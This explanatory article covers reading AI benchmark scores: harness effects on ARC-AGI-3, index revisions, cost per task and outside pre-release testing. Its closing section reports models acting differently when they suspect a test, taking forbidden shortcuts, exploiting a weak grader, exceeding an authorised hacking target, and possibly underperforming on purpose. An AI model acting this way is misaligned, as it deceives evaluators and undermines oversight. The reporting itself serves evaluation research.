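ARC Prize, the organisation that created the games, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes Astra writes for itself.

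| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's results much more than the effort level did. With OpenAI's features, Astra did almost as well without reasoning as at maximum effort, and its best run was cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the standard harness, it did worse at low effort than with no reasoning.

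Both scores are valid. A company that builds on OpenAI's interface can use those features and should expect results closer to the higher score on similar tasks. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models under equal conditions. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and its footnote mentions changed settings only for Astra. If Opus 5 ran in the standard harness, Astra's like-for-like lead was still about 32 points, rather than 70.

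Independent scores can also be hard to compare. OpenAI's table quotes 61.2 for Astra and 65.7 for Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Artificial Analysis has since listed Astra at 57 and, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 at 65. Fable 5.2's slightly lower score is more likely to reflect a revision of the index than a worse model, since Astra's score fell by about four points without a new model.

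Outside testers also publish the time and cost per task, which matter to buyers and which headline tables tend to omit. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the index, while Astra took 19 minutes and cost $6.24. A company that chose Fable 5.2 would pay about four times as much for an eight-point lead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a failed task, which is not very high for a $54 refund.

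Some outside organisations test models before release, and developers include the findings in their documents. Anthropic reports in the system card for Fable 5.1 that METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment, and the card for Fable 5.2 has sections on tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. These testers have less reason than Anthropic to want a favourable result, but they depend on the company for access to the unreleased model.

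### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening. One problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model showed no suspicion in so few cases that testers can hardly compare how it behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't.

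A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour, and a small experiment in November suggests that it does for Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt the model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of trials, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

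The author calls the work very tentative and tested the added line in only one environment. Across a wider set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable's lower rate may partly reflect an ability to recognise the temptations rather than greater honesty, because it exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. For instance, a model might think a restriction was a puzzle it was supposed to get around.

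Hsu and Arnesen looked for a cause by changing what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. This fits the November experiment, in which the line that changed Fable's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measured. It may therefore be important to ask what a model thinks a test is for, not just whether it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use.

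These findings cast the most doubt on the behaviour scores in release documents. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gives the model a difficult or impossible hacking task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may be better at respecting limits, or it may have become better at recognising what such a test is about. Testers cannot tell which from the score, and a comparison with monitored real use would be more informative. They also cannot rely on Astra's written reasoning to show whether it suspects a test, since OpenAI found that reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

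Scores for solving tasks are less vulnerable to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If Astra solves a mathematics problem correctly, the answer is right either way. A model could deliberately do badly, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score might bring, but it cannot fake a correct solution when the grader checks the work properly. If the grader is weak, a model that recognises a benchmark can look for a way to pass without solving the task, so the most reliable scores come from tasks with graders that are hard to trick.
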